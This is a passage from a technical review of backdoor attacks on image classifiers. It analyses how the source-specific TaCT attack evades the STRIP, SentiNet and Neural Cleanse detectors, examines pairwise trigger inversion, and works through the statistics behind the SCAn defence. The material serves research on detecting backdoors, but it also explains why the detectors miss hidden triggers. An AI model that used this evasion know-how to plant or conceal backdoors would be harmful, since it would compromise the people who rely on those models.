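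Tang and colleagues ran these detectors on networks infected with TaCT and on networks with source-agnostic backdoors. For TaCT on GTSRB, they used one source class and 400 cover images from two other classes. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,500 cover images from three classes. The table shows each detector's FPR at a TPR of 95%. Random flagging would again give an FPR of 95%.

| Detector | What it judges | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
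| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | Images | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | Images | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |

### Blending and pasting images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) screens inputs to a deployed model. The defender blends an input with each of N randomly drawn clean images and passes the blends through the network. If the input is clean, the network usually spreads its probability over several classes. If the input carries a source-agnostic trigger, the network assigns nearly all the probability to the target class, whatever the other image shows.

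STRIP measures this spread as Shannon entropy, averaged over the blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. H is 0 if the network puts all its probability on one class every time, and 1 if it always divides it evenly between two classes. STRIP flags an input whose H falls below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues argue that predictions for a triggered input stay the same from one blend to the next, but H doesn't measure agreement between blends. If the network assigned every blend to a different class with full confidence, H would still be 0. This seems to matter little in practice, because blending a clean input usually does spread the probabilities across classes.

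The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs, by fitting a bell curve to their entropies and choosing the value below which 1% should fall. In Gao and colleagues' GTSRB test, clean inputs had an average entropy of 0.53, the threshold was 0.081, and all 2,000 triggered images fell below it.

TaCT interferes with this because blending damages the source's features, which the backdoor needs. Suppose the defender blends a photo of the administrator in the odd glasses with a photo of a colleague. The glasses fade but usually remain recognisable, which is enough for a source-agnostic backdoor. A source-specific backdoor also needs the administrator's face, which is now mixed with the colleague's. The cover images also trained the network to ignore the glasses on colleagues, so the prediction is about as uncertain as for any other blend.

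Tang and colleagues add that the number of classes matters, because a blend is more likely to activate the backdoor if the second picture also comes from the source class. If the defender draws all classes equally often, this happens in one blend in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in 43 on GTSRB. Gao and colleagues found ten blends per input enough to detect a conventional attack on GTSRB, but with that number, about four inputs in five would never be paired with a source-class image.

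To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues had STRIP blend inputs only with source-class images, an advantage no real defender has. The FPR fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10, so a shortage of source-class images is only part of the problem. They attribute the rest to interference between the two blended images, which destroys some source-class features even when both images have them.

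The number of classes also can't fully explain why STRIP does worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. When every blend uses a source-class image, the number of classes no longer affects the chance of drawing one, yet the FPR is still nearly five times as high on GTSRB. Blending may degrade road signs more than the objects in CIFAR-10, but no experiment tests this.

STRIP does much better than chance on CIFAR-10, but that result depends on letting 5% of triggered images through. At a TPR of 99%, the FPR rises to 71.8%, or 39.4% with source-class images only. Either rate would reject too many legitimate inputs for the filter to be of use in a deployed system.

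Gao and colleagues had already tested a source-specific trigger, although they placed such triggers outside their threat model. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered inputs differed visibly, so they thought STRIP could work for a defender who already had some triggered inputs. But they assumed a defender with no such inputs, so they concluded that STRIP, SentiNet and Neural Cleanse "appear to be ineffective" against source-specific triggers, and left the problem to future work.

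They gave no error rates for this test, and it was easy for STRIP because seven of the ten classes were source classes, so about 70% of randomly drawn images come from a source class. With a single source class, the figure is 10%.

SentiNet finds the region of an input that most influenced the classification, pastes it onto clean images rather than blending it in, and counts how many the network then misclassifies. A large region can also cause errors just by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet pastes a patch of noise in the same place and records the network's confidence. It flags regions that cause many errors while noise in the same place leaves the confidence high.

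Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger, so it did not have to locate the region itself. Under TaCT, triggered inputs still looked like clean ones, because the trigger rarely changes the label of an image from outside the source class. A better method for finding the trigger would therefore not lower the 82.6% FPR on GTSRB.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network, an approach known as trigger inversion. In a clean network, a pattern that causes every road sign to be classified as a stop sign usually has to cover much of the image. If "stop" is the target of a source-agnostic backdoor, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough. An unusually small pattern for a class therefore suggests that the class is the target.

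For each class t, the defender searches for the mask κ and pattern δ that minimise

Σₓ ℓ(t, F(A(x))) + λ·|κ|.

The sum runs over clean images x, and A(x) is the image with the pattern added through the mask. The loss ℓ is high when the network does not assign the altered image to t, and |κ| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels. The weight λ sets the trade-off between a small mask and an effective one. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. For a 16-pixel trigger on GTSRB, the search produced a mask with a norm of 14.71.

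The defender now has one norm per class and looks for outliers with the anomaly index,

|norm − median| / (1.4826·MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the norms from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations when the norms follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. All six infected networks in Wang and colleagues' main tests had an index above 3, while the clean versions had an index below 2.

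Under TaCT, the attacker's trigger no longer solves this optimisation problem, because it works on nearly all images from the source class but on only about 5% of the rest, far short of 99%. The search has to find another pattern that also works on the remaining classes, as it would for an uninfected target, so the resulting norm is much the same as for any other class.

Tang and colleagues ran the original Neural Cleanse code on their 1,376 infected GTSRB networks, which pair each possible target class with each of 32 triggers. At the standard threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes, a recall of 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 uninfected classes, so only 2.8% of its 3,185 flags were correct.

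These results are close to chance. Neural Cleanse flagged 5.4% of the uninfected classes, and at that rate it would have flagged about 74 of the target classes. Picking one class at random from each network would have been right 2.3% of the time.

In an appendix, Tang and colleagues tested whether the loss of trigger dominance is responsible. They ran Neural Cleanse on five infected networks whose triggers sent different shares of all images to the target class. The norm of the recovered mask shrank as this share grew. At a share of 50%, it fell below the first quartile of the other classes' norms, and they counted it as an outlier from that share upward.

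This is a lenient criterion, since a quarter of the uninfected classes also lie below the first quartile. On a bell curve, the first quartile is only 0.67 standard deviations below the median, and Neural Cleanse requires a gap of two. The test supports the link between dominance and detection, though in only five networks. It doesn't show that Neural Cleanse would flag a trigger with a share of 50%, and TaCT's share is well below that.

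ABS, a detector that looks for a single neuron activated by the trigger, also did badly against TaCT. Its FPR on CIFAR-10 was 64.3% at a TPR of 95%.

Later papers often repeat the conclusion without retesting it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists a source-agnostic trigger as an explicit assumption of Neural Cleanse and similar methods. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) says that most countermeasures are ineffective against source-specific backdoors, but its experiments use only source-agnostic ones.

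### Searching one pair of classes at a time

Wang and colleagues had anticipated this weakness and proposed searching for a pattern that sends images from a single class s to class t, rather than one that sends every image to t, and repeating the search for every pair of classes. The real trigger is again a solution for the attacker's pair, so the mask found for that pair should be small. They planted a backdoor for one pair of digits in an MNIST network and reported that the modified detector found it, but they gave no figures and left a detailed evaluation to future work.

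*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) bases its detector on a pairwise search. For every ordered pair of classes (s, t), the defender estimates the smallest change that, when added to images from s, makes the network classify at least a share π of them as t. This detector targets triggers too faint to see, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for patches. *UMD* (2023) applies pairwise searches to both types of trigger, for backdoors with any combination of source and target classes.

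*UMD* also explains why π is hard to choose. A high value makes the search more likely to recover something close to the real trigger, but if π is too high, even the real trigger may not reach it.

The main objection to pairwise search is the amount of computation it needs. Neural Cleanse normally runs N searches for N classes, and trying every pair multiplies this by about N. Wang and colleagues say that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra factor to log N. They don't give the details, but the defender would presumably split the possible source classes into two halves, search for a separate pattern that works on each half, keep the half with the smaller mask and split again.

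Tang and colleagues reply that this shortcut fails under TaCT, so the defender needs about N² searches. Each split requires searching a mixed group of classes, and the recall of 6.5% shows that such a search reveals almost nothing about a source-specific backdoor. If the first split is no better than chance, later splits can't correct it.

This argument is convincing for large groups. But Tang and colleagues measured the recall with all the other classes in one group, and small groups might work better. In a group of two equally large classes, the real trigger would work on about half of the images. Searching source classes in pairs rather than one at a time would halve the number of searches, although the total would still grow with N².

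How much the dispute matters depends on the number of classes. On YouTube Face, a dataset of 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per search on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all the classes. At that speed, the two estimates work out as follows:

| Dataset | Classes (N) | N log₂ N searches | Time | N(N − 1) searches | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
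| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 33 | 8 minutes | 90 | 22 minutes |
| GTSRB | 43 | 233 | 57 minutes | 1,806 | 7.3 hours |
| ILSVRC2012 | 1,001 | about 10,000 | 1.7 days | about 1 million | 169 days |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | about 13,200 | 2.2 days | about 1.6 million | 278 days |
| MegaFace | 647,608 | about 12.5 million | 5.8 years | about 419 billion | 194,000 years |

Actual running times depend heavily on the network. For larger face-recognition networks with 2,622 classes, Wang and colleagues report that a full run of ordinary Neural Cleanse can take 17 days, or more than nine minutes per search. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that its pair-by-pair search took an average of 2,775 seconds on CIFAR-10 with two graphics cards. That is about 31 seconds per pair, and at the same rate GTSRB would take around 15 hours.

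Tang and colleagues are therefore right that pairwise search is impractical for very large numbers of classes, but N² searches are feasible on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Wang and colleagues reduced the YouTube Face run from 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones. The same proportional saving would cut the pairwise estimate for that dataset to about ten weeks.

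### How well pairwise search works

*CASSOCK* measures how often pairwise detection succeeds. Its "extended Neural Cleanse" searches every pair of classes and flags a network as infected if any mask is abnormally small. The baseline attack is a plain source-specific backdoor that puts the same small square in the attack images and the cover images. The detector caught 41% of 100 networks infected this way on CIFAR-10 and 46% of 100 on GTSRB. Each network had a randomly chosen source and target class.

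These rates are far higher than the 6.5% recall of ordinary Neural Cleanse on GTSRB, but they measure something different. Tang and colleagues counted a success only when the detector flagged the actual target class. *CASSOCK* counts a network as detected if any pair looks abnormal, even the wrong one.

All the networks in each group were infected, so the detection rates also come without a false-positive rate. A pairwise detector tests many pairs, and each is a chance for a false alarm. If the norms followed a bell curve and the threshold stayed at 2, about 2.3% of pairs would fall below it by chance. This would average two pairs per CIFAR-10 network and 41 per GTSRB network, so nearly every clean GTSRB network would appear infected. The actual detection rates are much lower, which suggests a stricter threshold or a different distribution of norms. Without clean networks for comparison,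 there is no way to tell how many detections were due to the backdoor.

The test also assumes that the defender knows the backdoor is source-specific. Even with that knowledge, the detector missed more than half of the infected networks, so the result only weakly supports *CASSOCK*'s claim that the detector can defend against the baseline attack.

The 99% requirement may have caused some of these misses. The attacker's trigger worked on 92.8% of source-class images on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on GTSRB. If the extended version kept the requirement, the real trigger did not meet it, and the search had to find a more effective pattern. It may be able to find one, since patterns recovered by Neural Cleanse sometimes work better than the original triggers, but the mask may need to be larger.

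Natural similarity between classes is another likely cause. A pattern that has to turn every road sign into an "80" must work even on signs that look nothing like an "80", so the masks for uninfected classes are all fairly large. In a pairwise search, turning a "30" into an "80" may take only a few pixels. Similar pairs would produce small masks in a clean network too, which makes the attacker's pair harder to identify.

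*Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that inversion research has focused more on identifying the infected class than on reconstructing the trigger precisely. Knowing the class is often enough to repair the network, because retraining can weaken the backdoor even with a poor copy of the trigger. But when an attack hides its trigger among the features of the source class, an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead of the trigger.

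The method in *Isolate Trigger* reaches detection accuracies of 0.96 to 0.99 across six combinations of dataset and attack, including 0.99 for a *CASSOCK* attack on PubFig, a dataset of public figures' faces. The pairwise search in *CASSOCK* caught at most a quarter of the networks infected with that paper's modified attacks, though it was tested on other datasets. The *Isolate Trigger* results are good evidence that inversion can find some source-specific backdoors. However, the six combinations do not include TaCT, and a result on one face dataset may not carry over to road signs, where many classes look alike.

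Inversion has also done well in broader trials. TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US intelligence agency IARPA, tested detectors that several teams developed over successive rounds. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. In two rounds on object detection, a team from Purdue University achieved AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen infected model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

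The rounds covered different tasks, so this success rate can't be used as an estimate for source-specific backdoors. The TrojAI report also warns that inversion often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and can perform poorly when several triggers share a target class or when a trigger closely resembles ordinary image content.

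## Modelling a representation as identity plus variation

SCAn relies on the fact that a poisoning attack puts mislabelled images into one class and leaves the others largely unchanged. In the earlier example, the gap between attack images and genuine images raised the target class's variance along one direction from 1 to 10. A defender can't tell from the target class alone that 10 is too high, but it is obvious if the other classes all have a variance of about 1 along that direction.

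Tang and colleagues build this comparison on a simple model. The representation of an image from class t is

r = μ_t + ε,

where the identity μ_t is the same vector for every image in the class and the variation ε differs from image to image. Both are Gaussian, with μ drawn from N(0, S_μ) and ε from N(0, S_ε). The between-class covariance S_μ describes how classes differ from each other, and the within-class covariance S_ε describes how images of one class differ.

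The model assumes that the identity and the variation are independent, and that the variation has the same distribution in every clean class and among the genuine images of the target class. Tang and colleagues give the example of a smile, which changes many people's faces in a similar way. A defender could then learn the effect of a smile from one group of people and apply it to another.

In a poisoned target class, genuine images have representations of the form μ₁ + ε and attack images have representations of the form μ₂ + ε. The identities μ₁ and μ₂ differ, but the variation ε has the same distribution in both groups, so both components of the Gaussian mixture have covariance S_ε. The defender can estimate S_ε from other data, and then only has to find the two means and which images belong to each group.

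Cover images complicate this slightly. In the GTSRB comparisons, about 18% of the images in an average cover class carried the trigger. These images keep their correct labels, so in the model, the trigger is another source of variation within those classes.

### From face verification to backdoors

The model comes from face verification, the task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. Tang and colleagues trace the decomposition to a 2004 subspace framework by Wang and Tang, which they say splits an image into within-class, between-class and noise components. They assume that a well-trained network removes most of the noise, leaving the within-class and between-class components.

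Chen, Cao and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Face Revisited*, instead describe Wang and Tang's framework as splitting the difference between two faces, rather than a single face, into an intrinsic difference, a transformation difference and noise. They object to working with differences because subtraction discards information. Two pairs of photos can have the same difference but lie in separate parts of the space.

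"Bayesian Face Revisited: A Joint Formulation" models each face as μ + ε, where μ is the person's identity and ε is the variation between photos of that person. Its method, joint Bayesian, compares how probable two photos are if they share one μ with how probable they are if each has its own. SCAn takes its model and estimation procedure from this paper and uses them to test whether all the images with one label share an identity.

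Joint Bayesian is closely related to probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). Ordinary linear discriminant analysis finds the directions in which classes differ most relative to the spread within them. Ioffe (2006), in *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, added a Gaussian distribution for the class centres so that the method could also handle people absent from the training data. All classes have the same within-class covariance, so this is SCAn's model in different notation. Wang, Xu and Ou (2016), in *Joint Bayesian Gaussian discriminant analysis for speaker verification*, give joint Bayesian and the "two-covariance" form of PLDA the same equation. The two methods differ in how they estimate the covariances.

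Chen, Cao and colleagues present PLDA as a rival method that works well only when its hidden variables have few dimensions. This criticism applies to the version in Prince and Elder (2007), *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis for Inferences About Identity*, which has a separate noise term and requires the user to choose the number of dimensions, but not to Ioffe's version, which doesn't require that choice.

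Face recognition researchers had also already applied the model to neural networks' representations. *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning* (2015) calls joint Bayesian the most widely used method of its kind for features learned by convolutional networks.

### Estimating the two parts

The defender observes only r, so they have to infer the identities, the variations and the two covariances together. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the identities and variations from the current covariances and recomputing the covariances from those estimates. SCAn runs EM on the clean reference set.

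For a class with m clean images, the procedure stacks the representations into one vector, [r₁; …; r_m]. The images share the same identity, so the representations of any two have covariance S_μ. Each image also has its own variation, which adds S_ε to the covariance of its representation with itself. The covariance of the stacked vector is therefore a block matrix with S_μ + S_ε on the diagonal and S_μ everywhere else.

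The expected identity and variations follow from the inverse of this grid. Inverting it directly would be slow, since 23 images with 512 coordinates each already give a matrix with 11,776 rows. The blocks repeat, however, so the inverse requires only operations on 512-by-512 matrices. The formulas in the appendix to the SCAn paper multiply out to

μ̂ = m·S_μ·(m·S_μ + S_ε)⁻¹·r̄ and ε̂ⱼ = rⱼ − μ̂,

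where r̄ is the average of the m representations.

In one dimension, suppose that S_μ = 9 and S_ε = 1, and that three images with the same identity have representations 5, 6 and 7. The covariance matrix of the three representations has 10 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere. The estimated identity is the average, 6, multiplied by 27/28, or about 5.79. Subtracting it from each representation gives estimated variations of about −0.79, 0.21 and 1.21.

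The estimated identity is below 6 because the model's prior for identities is centred on zero, and three images do not fully outweigh it. With a single image at 6, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the estimate 5.4. With 23 images the multiplier would be 0.995, and as m grows the estimate approaches the class mean. The estimate shrinks towards zero much more in directions where classes hardly differ. If S_μ were 0.01, 23 images would give a multiplier of only 0.19.

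The pull is towards zero because the model assumes that the representations average zero over all classes. Chen, Cao and colleagues subtract the overall mean first. SCAn's appendix omits this step, but it is necessary on GTSRB. The penultimate layer there uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is positive unless every output is zero.

The formula in *Supplemental material for "Bayesian Face Revisited"* (2012) would give wrong results if implemented, because it has m + 1 where SCAn's appendix correctly has m. Multiplying the matrices confirms m, and the supplement's own formula for two images agrees. In the example, m + 1 would put the identity at 4.38, below all three images.

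The second step sets S_μ to the covariance of the estimated identities and S_ε to the covariance of the estimated variations. Chen, Cao and colleagues call the procedure "EM-like" because this step treats the estimates as exact, while true EM adds back the uncertainty remaining in each one.

The shortcut makes S_ε too small. With very many classes of three images each, and true values of 9 for S_μ and 1 for S_ε, the repeated updates converge to about 8.9 and 0.67. S_ε is too small by a fraction of roughly 1/m, where m is the number of images per class, so the error would be about 4% with 23 images per class. If the error were proportionally the same in every direction, it would matter little to a method that compares classes with each other.

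When Wang, Xu and Ou applied both versions to speech, with about ten recordings per speaker, exact EM converged but the shortcut diverged. Chen, Cao and colleagues did not have this problem with faces. Random starting values gave almost the same verification accuracy, 89.4%, as starting from the ordinary between-class and within-class covariances. Using those covariances without EM gave 87.8%.

For classes of equal size, the defender doesn't need EM at all. Ioffe gives the exact answer in closed form:

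S_ε = m/(m − 1)·S_w and S_μ = S_b − S_w/(m − 1),

where S_w is the average squared deviation of images from their class mean, and S_b is that of class means from the overall mean. In the example, S_w would be 0.67 and S_b 9.33, and the formulas return 1 and 9. If S_μ comes out negative in some direction, Ioffe sets it to zero there.

*Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015) avoided EM partly because some of its test subjects had only one image. A class with only one image provides no direct evidence about S_ε because there is no second image to compare it with.

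### How many clean images a covariance needs

Because all classes share one covariance, the defender can estimate it from images of every class instead of just one. But SCAn estimates it from only the clean reference set, which may be a small fraction of the training set.

Subtracting the means of GTSRB's 43 classes removes 43 degrees of freedom, so N clean images can vary around those means in at most N − 43 directions. The representation has 512 coordinates, so the defender needs at least 555 clean images for the estimated within-class covariance to be invertible.

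A good estimate requires more than the minimum number of images. The table shows how far the estimated variance can be from the true variance in the worst directions, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on the covariances of random data. The calculation assumes independent Gaussian variation and an ordinary within-class covariance.

| Clean images | Images per dimension | Estimated variance as a multiple of the true variance |
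| --- | --- | --- |
| 392 (1% of GTSRB) | 0.8 | 0 to 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.07 to 3.0 |
| 3,921 (10% of GTSRB) | 7.7 | 0.40 to 1.9 |
| 39,209 (all of GTSRB) | 77 | 0.78 to 1.2 |

An estimate of the variance along any one direction chosen in advance would be much more accurate, with a typical error of about 5% at 1,000 images. But the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, which gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the defender has underestimated most. Squared distances are on average 2.2 times too large with 1,000 clean images, but only 15% too large with 3,921.

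With fewer than 555 images, the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions. Any deviation in those directions would count as infinitely many standard deviations, so the defender has to change the calculation. The defender could ignore those directions, but the gap between attack images and genuine images may lie along one of them. The defender could instead add a small constant to every variance, but the result would then depend on the constant. Ioffe mentions the common practice of first reducing the data to its principal components, which can also remove the gap.

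The appendix specifies none of these remedies. Chen, Cao and colleagues start from an invertible random matrix, but this doesn't help for long because the updates replace it. Tang and colleagues report that SCAn worked with clean sets well below 555 images on GTSRB, so their code presumably handles the problem, and how it does so could affect the results considerably.

S_μ has a similar problem that more clean images wouldn't solve, because it depends on the number of classes. The 43 identities on GTSRB can span at most 43 of the 512 dimensions, and the ten on CIFAR-10 at most ten. This was much less of a problem for Chen, Cao and colleagues, who had 99,773 photos of 2,995 people and used 2,000 dimensions.

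This limit applies to every identity that SCAn estimates. The formula for μ̂ begins with the factor S_μ, so the result always lies in the space that the clean identities span. If attack images differed from genuine ones only along a direction outside that space, the formula would give both groups the same identity. Attack images must receive the target's label, which limits how they can differ but doesn't rule this case out. A defender could avoid the problem by using the plain mean of each group, which would be almost as accurate for groups of several hundred images.

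### Whether classes really share their variation

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for tasks in which the same variation affects every class. They give faces and traffic signs as examples. Signs fit this assumption particularly well because they are flat and rigid, and a change of light, distance or angle affects a "30" in much the same way as an "80".

The assumption that all classes vary in the same way is more doubtful for general objects. A cat can curl up or stretch out, but a truck can't. Some classes are also more varied than others. "Ship", for example, covers both sailing boats and container ships. Tang and colleagues nevertheless tested SCAn on CIFAR-10 and ILSVRC2012, where it could succeed only if it tolerates some violation of the assumption.

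A single Gaussian may be too simple even for faces. Lu and Tang (2014) criticise Bayesian face recognition for this reason, because one distribution has to cover variation in pose, lighting, ageing, make-up and hairstyle. They say that joint Bayesian left the problem unsolved. In speech research, Kenny's slides, *Bayesian speaker verification with heavy tailed priors*, put question marks beside both the independence and Gaussian assumptions.

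The assumption also concerns representations rather than images. Two faces can change in the same way when they smile, but their representations can still move by different vectors because a network's layers are not linear. ReLU makes exact equality very unlikely. A coordinate that is zero for every "stop" sign and positive for most "yield" signs has no variance in the first class and some in the second. The variation then depends on the identity, which violates both assumptions.

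Training also affects the variation. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) reports that giving more weight to the part of the training objective that pulls photos of the same person together greatly reduced the variation within each person. Ordinary classifiers can show a similar effect, called neural collapse, when training continues after the network fits its training images. The variation within each class then shrinks towards zero.

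Neural collapse would make the within-class covariances equal only because they would all approach zero. The variation that remains could still differ in shape between classes, and S_ε⁻¹ magnifies it. Neural collapse also applies to training images, while SCAn's clean images may come from test data, as they did in the comparisons with other detectors. Test images usually vary more, so an S_ε estimated from them may overstate the variation in the training images that SCAn examines.

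Tang and colleagues state the assumption that classes share the same variation, but do not test it. Testing it directly would be difficult on GTSRB. An average class has fewer than two images per dimension, so even two classes with identical true covariances would produce very different estimates. Comparing the variance along a few directions chosen in advance would be more informative.

If the assumption fails, a clean class can look poisoned. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 along some direction where the shared estimate is 1. Splitting this single Gaussian cloud at its mean along that direction gives two groups whose means are 3.2 apart, or 3.2 standard deviations by the shared estimate. This is about the separation that SPECTRE's results implied for real attack images.

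There is some evidence of this effect in MegaFace. Tang and colleagues noticed that SCAn scored clean classes containing both baby and adult photos of one person as more suspicious than other clean classes, but much less suspicious than infected ones.

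## Splitting each class in two and testing the split

Once the defender has estimated S_ε, SCAn splits every class, clean or poisoned, into two subgroups and measures how much better two means fit the class than one. Two means almost always fit better, so whether SCAn flags a class depends on how its improvement compares with that of the other classes.

### The splitting loop

Tang and colleagues start from Fisher's linear discriminant, the two-group form of linear discriminant analysis. For two groups whose members are already known, it finds the direction v that maximises

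(vᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂))² / (vᵀ(S₁ + S₂)v).

SCAn's model gives both groups the covariance S_ε. The solution, up to its length, is then

v = S_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

This direction can differ a lot from the line between the means. Suppose each group has a variance of 25 along a wide axis and 1 along a narrow axis, and the means are 5 apart along the wide axis and 2 apart along the narrow one. Then v has a component of 0.2 along the wide axis and 2 along the narrow one, so it points mostly along the narrow axis even though the means are farther apart along the wide one. The means are 2.2 standard deviations apart along v, but only 1.2 apart along the line between them.

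The defender doesn't know which images carry the trigger, so SCAn has to find the groups and their means together:

1. Assign each image in the class to subgroup 1 or subgroup 2 at random.
2. Estimate the identities μ₁ and μ₂ from the images currently in each subgroup.
3. Compute v from the two identities.
4. Project every representation onto v, and relabel each image according to the side of a threshold t on which it falls.
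5. Repeat from step 2 until the division stops changing.

The threshold is t = ½(μ₁ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₂), which is the value of vᵀr halfway between the two means.

The labels in Tang and colleagues' printed rule for step 4 appear to be reversed. The rule puts an image in subgroup 1 if vᵀr is below t and in subgroup 2 otherwise. But vᵀr is larger at μ₁ than at μ₂, so the images above the threshold are nearer μ₁. For example, in one dimension with S_ε = 1, μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 6, v is −6 and t is −18. An image at μ₁ has vᵀr = 0, which is above −18, so the printed rule puts it in subgroup 2.

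The slip is harmless inside the loop, because it only swaps the names of the subgroups on every pass and leaves the same images together. But a literal implementation that stopped only when no label changed would never stop, and one that combined the newest labels with the previous means would compare every image with the wrong mean. Putting images above t in subgroup 1 corrects the slip.

When the labels are not swapped, SCAn's loop is the 2-means algorithm that activation clustering uses, except that it measures distance in units of the within-class spread. It assigns each image to the subgroup with the nearer mean.

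The choice of coordinates affects the split. The ICA step in activation clustering also rescales the data, but it uses the spread of the class under examination, which includes the gap between the genuine and attack images. If q is 0.1 and D is 4, the variance along the gap is 1 + q(1 − q)D² = 2.44 in units of the within-class variance. Rescaling shrinks this to 1 and reduces the distance between the groups from 4 to 2.6. At that distance, 2-means does slightly better by splitting the genuine images in some other direction than by separating out the attack images. SCAn takes its scale from clean images, so the distance stays at 4.

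A random start can work because the class is wider along the gap than S_ε predicts, and each pass turns v towards the wider directions. Two random subgroups have nearly the same mean, so v begins in a more or less arbitrary direction. While the class still looks roughly Gaussian along v, one pass multiplies the gap's share of v, relative to the other directions, by about 1 + q(1 − q)D². At a factor of 2.44, ten passes multiply this share by about 7,500. With an attack fraction of 0.02 and the same D, the factor is 1.31 and ten passes multiply it by only 15.

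The loop can also converge to a poor split, as 2-means can. The published procedure uses only one random start, so the same class could score differently in two runs.

SCAn runs the loop once per class, so its computation grows linearly with the number of classes, while that of pairwise trigger inversion grows with the square. It doesn't retrain the network. BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.scan*, a reimplementation in an open-source benchmark, lets the user choose the layer that supplies the representations and the number of clean images. Both choices affect S_ε and therefore every later step.

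### The statistic J

SCAn next compares two hypotheses about the class. Under H₀, all its representations come from one Gaussian with mean μ_t. Under H₁, each representation comes from a Gaussian centred on the mean of its own subgroup. The Gaussians have covariance S_ε under both hypotheses.

J is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the data under H₁ and under H₀. Because the covariances are equal, most terms cancel, leaving

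J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_j)],

where the sum runs over the images in the class and μ_j is the mean of the subgroup that contains r. J is therefore the total drop in squared Mahalanobis distance when the defender measures each image from its subgroup's mean instead of from the class mean.

This sum has a much simpler form. Let N be the number of images in the class, q the share in the smaller subgroup (here subgroup 2), and D the Mahalanobis distance between the subgroup means. If the loop separates the attack images perfectly and they are a minority, q is the attack fraction.

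Deviations from a subgroup's own mean add up to zero. Measuring from the class mean instead therefore increases the average squared distance in that subgroup by exactly the squared distance between the two means. The class mean is (1 − q)μ₁ + qμ₂, which lies qD from μ₁ and (1 − q)D from μ₂. Adding up the increases for both subgroups gives

J = N(1 − q)·(qD)² + Nq·((1 − q)D)² = N·q(1 − q)·D².

The result is exact for any division of the class, correct or not, as long as all three means are ordinary averages. SCAn instead uses its estimated identities, which are nearly equal to the averages for subgroups of several hundred images, except when the gap extends outside the space that the clean identities span. D then includes only the part of the gap inside that space.

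In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) reach the same expression, n₁n₂/N times the squared distance, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clean and poisoned images. They assume that the division is already correct and drop the terms for the variation of individual images. They argue from the formula that SCAn depends on the proportion of poisoned images as well as on the distance between the groups.

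The dependence on the attack fraction is indeed strong. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when half the class is poisoned, 0.09 at an attack fraction of 0.1 and about 0.02 at an attack fraction of 0.02. But assuming the correct division ignores the J that the loop can get from a class with no poison.

### The score of a clean class

If a clean class is a single Gaussian cloud, the loop cuts it in half along some direction, so q is 0.5. The means of the two halves lie 0.80 standard deviations on either side of the centre, so D is 1.60 and J is 2N/π, or about 0.64N.

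Separating the attack images from the genuine images gives a higher J than halving the genuine images only if q(1 − q)D² exceeds 0.64. D must therefore exceed about 2.7 when the attack fraction q is 0.1, and about 5.7 when it is 0.02. This calculation, which neither Tang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues make, assumes that the defender knows S_ε exactly and has many more images than dimensions.

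Poison can still be detected below these distances because it widens the class along the gap. With an attack fraction of 0.1 and a D of 2.7, the best cut along the gap gives a J of about 1.0N, well above 0.64N. But the subgroups no longer match the two populations. Out of 1,000 images, about 250 genuine ones would be grouped with the attack images. SCAn could therefore flag the class correctly without reliably identifying which images to remove.

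The assumption of many images is generous for GTSRB, where an average class has 912 images and the representation has 512 dimensions. A random split would already give a J of 512 on average, and the loop raises J further by fitting chance patterns. For Gaussian data, Chevet's inequality limits J to roughly (0.80 + √(d/N))²·N, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of images. With 512 dimensions and 912 images, the limit is 2.4N.

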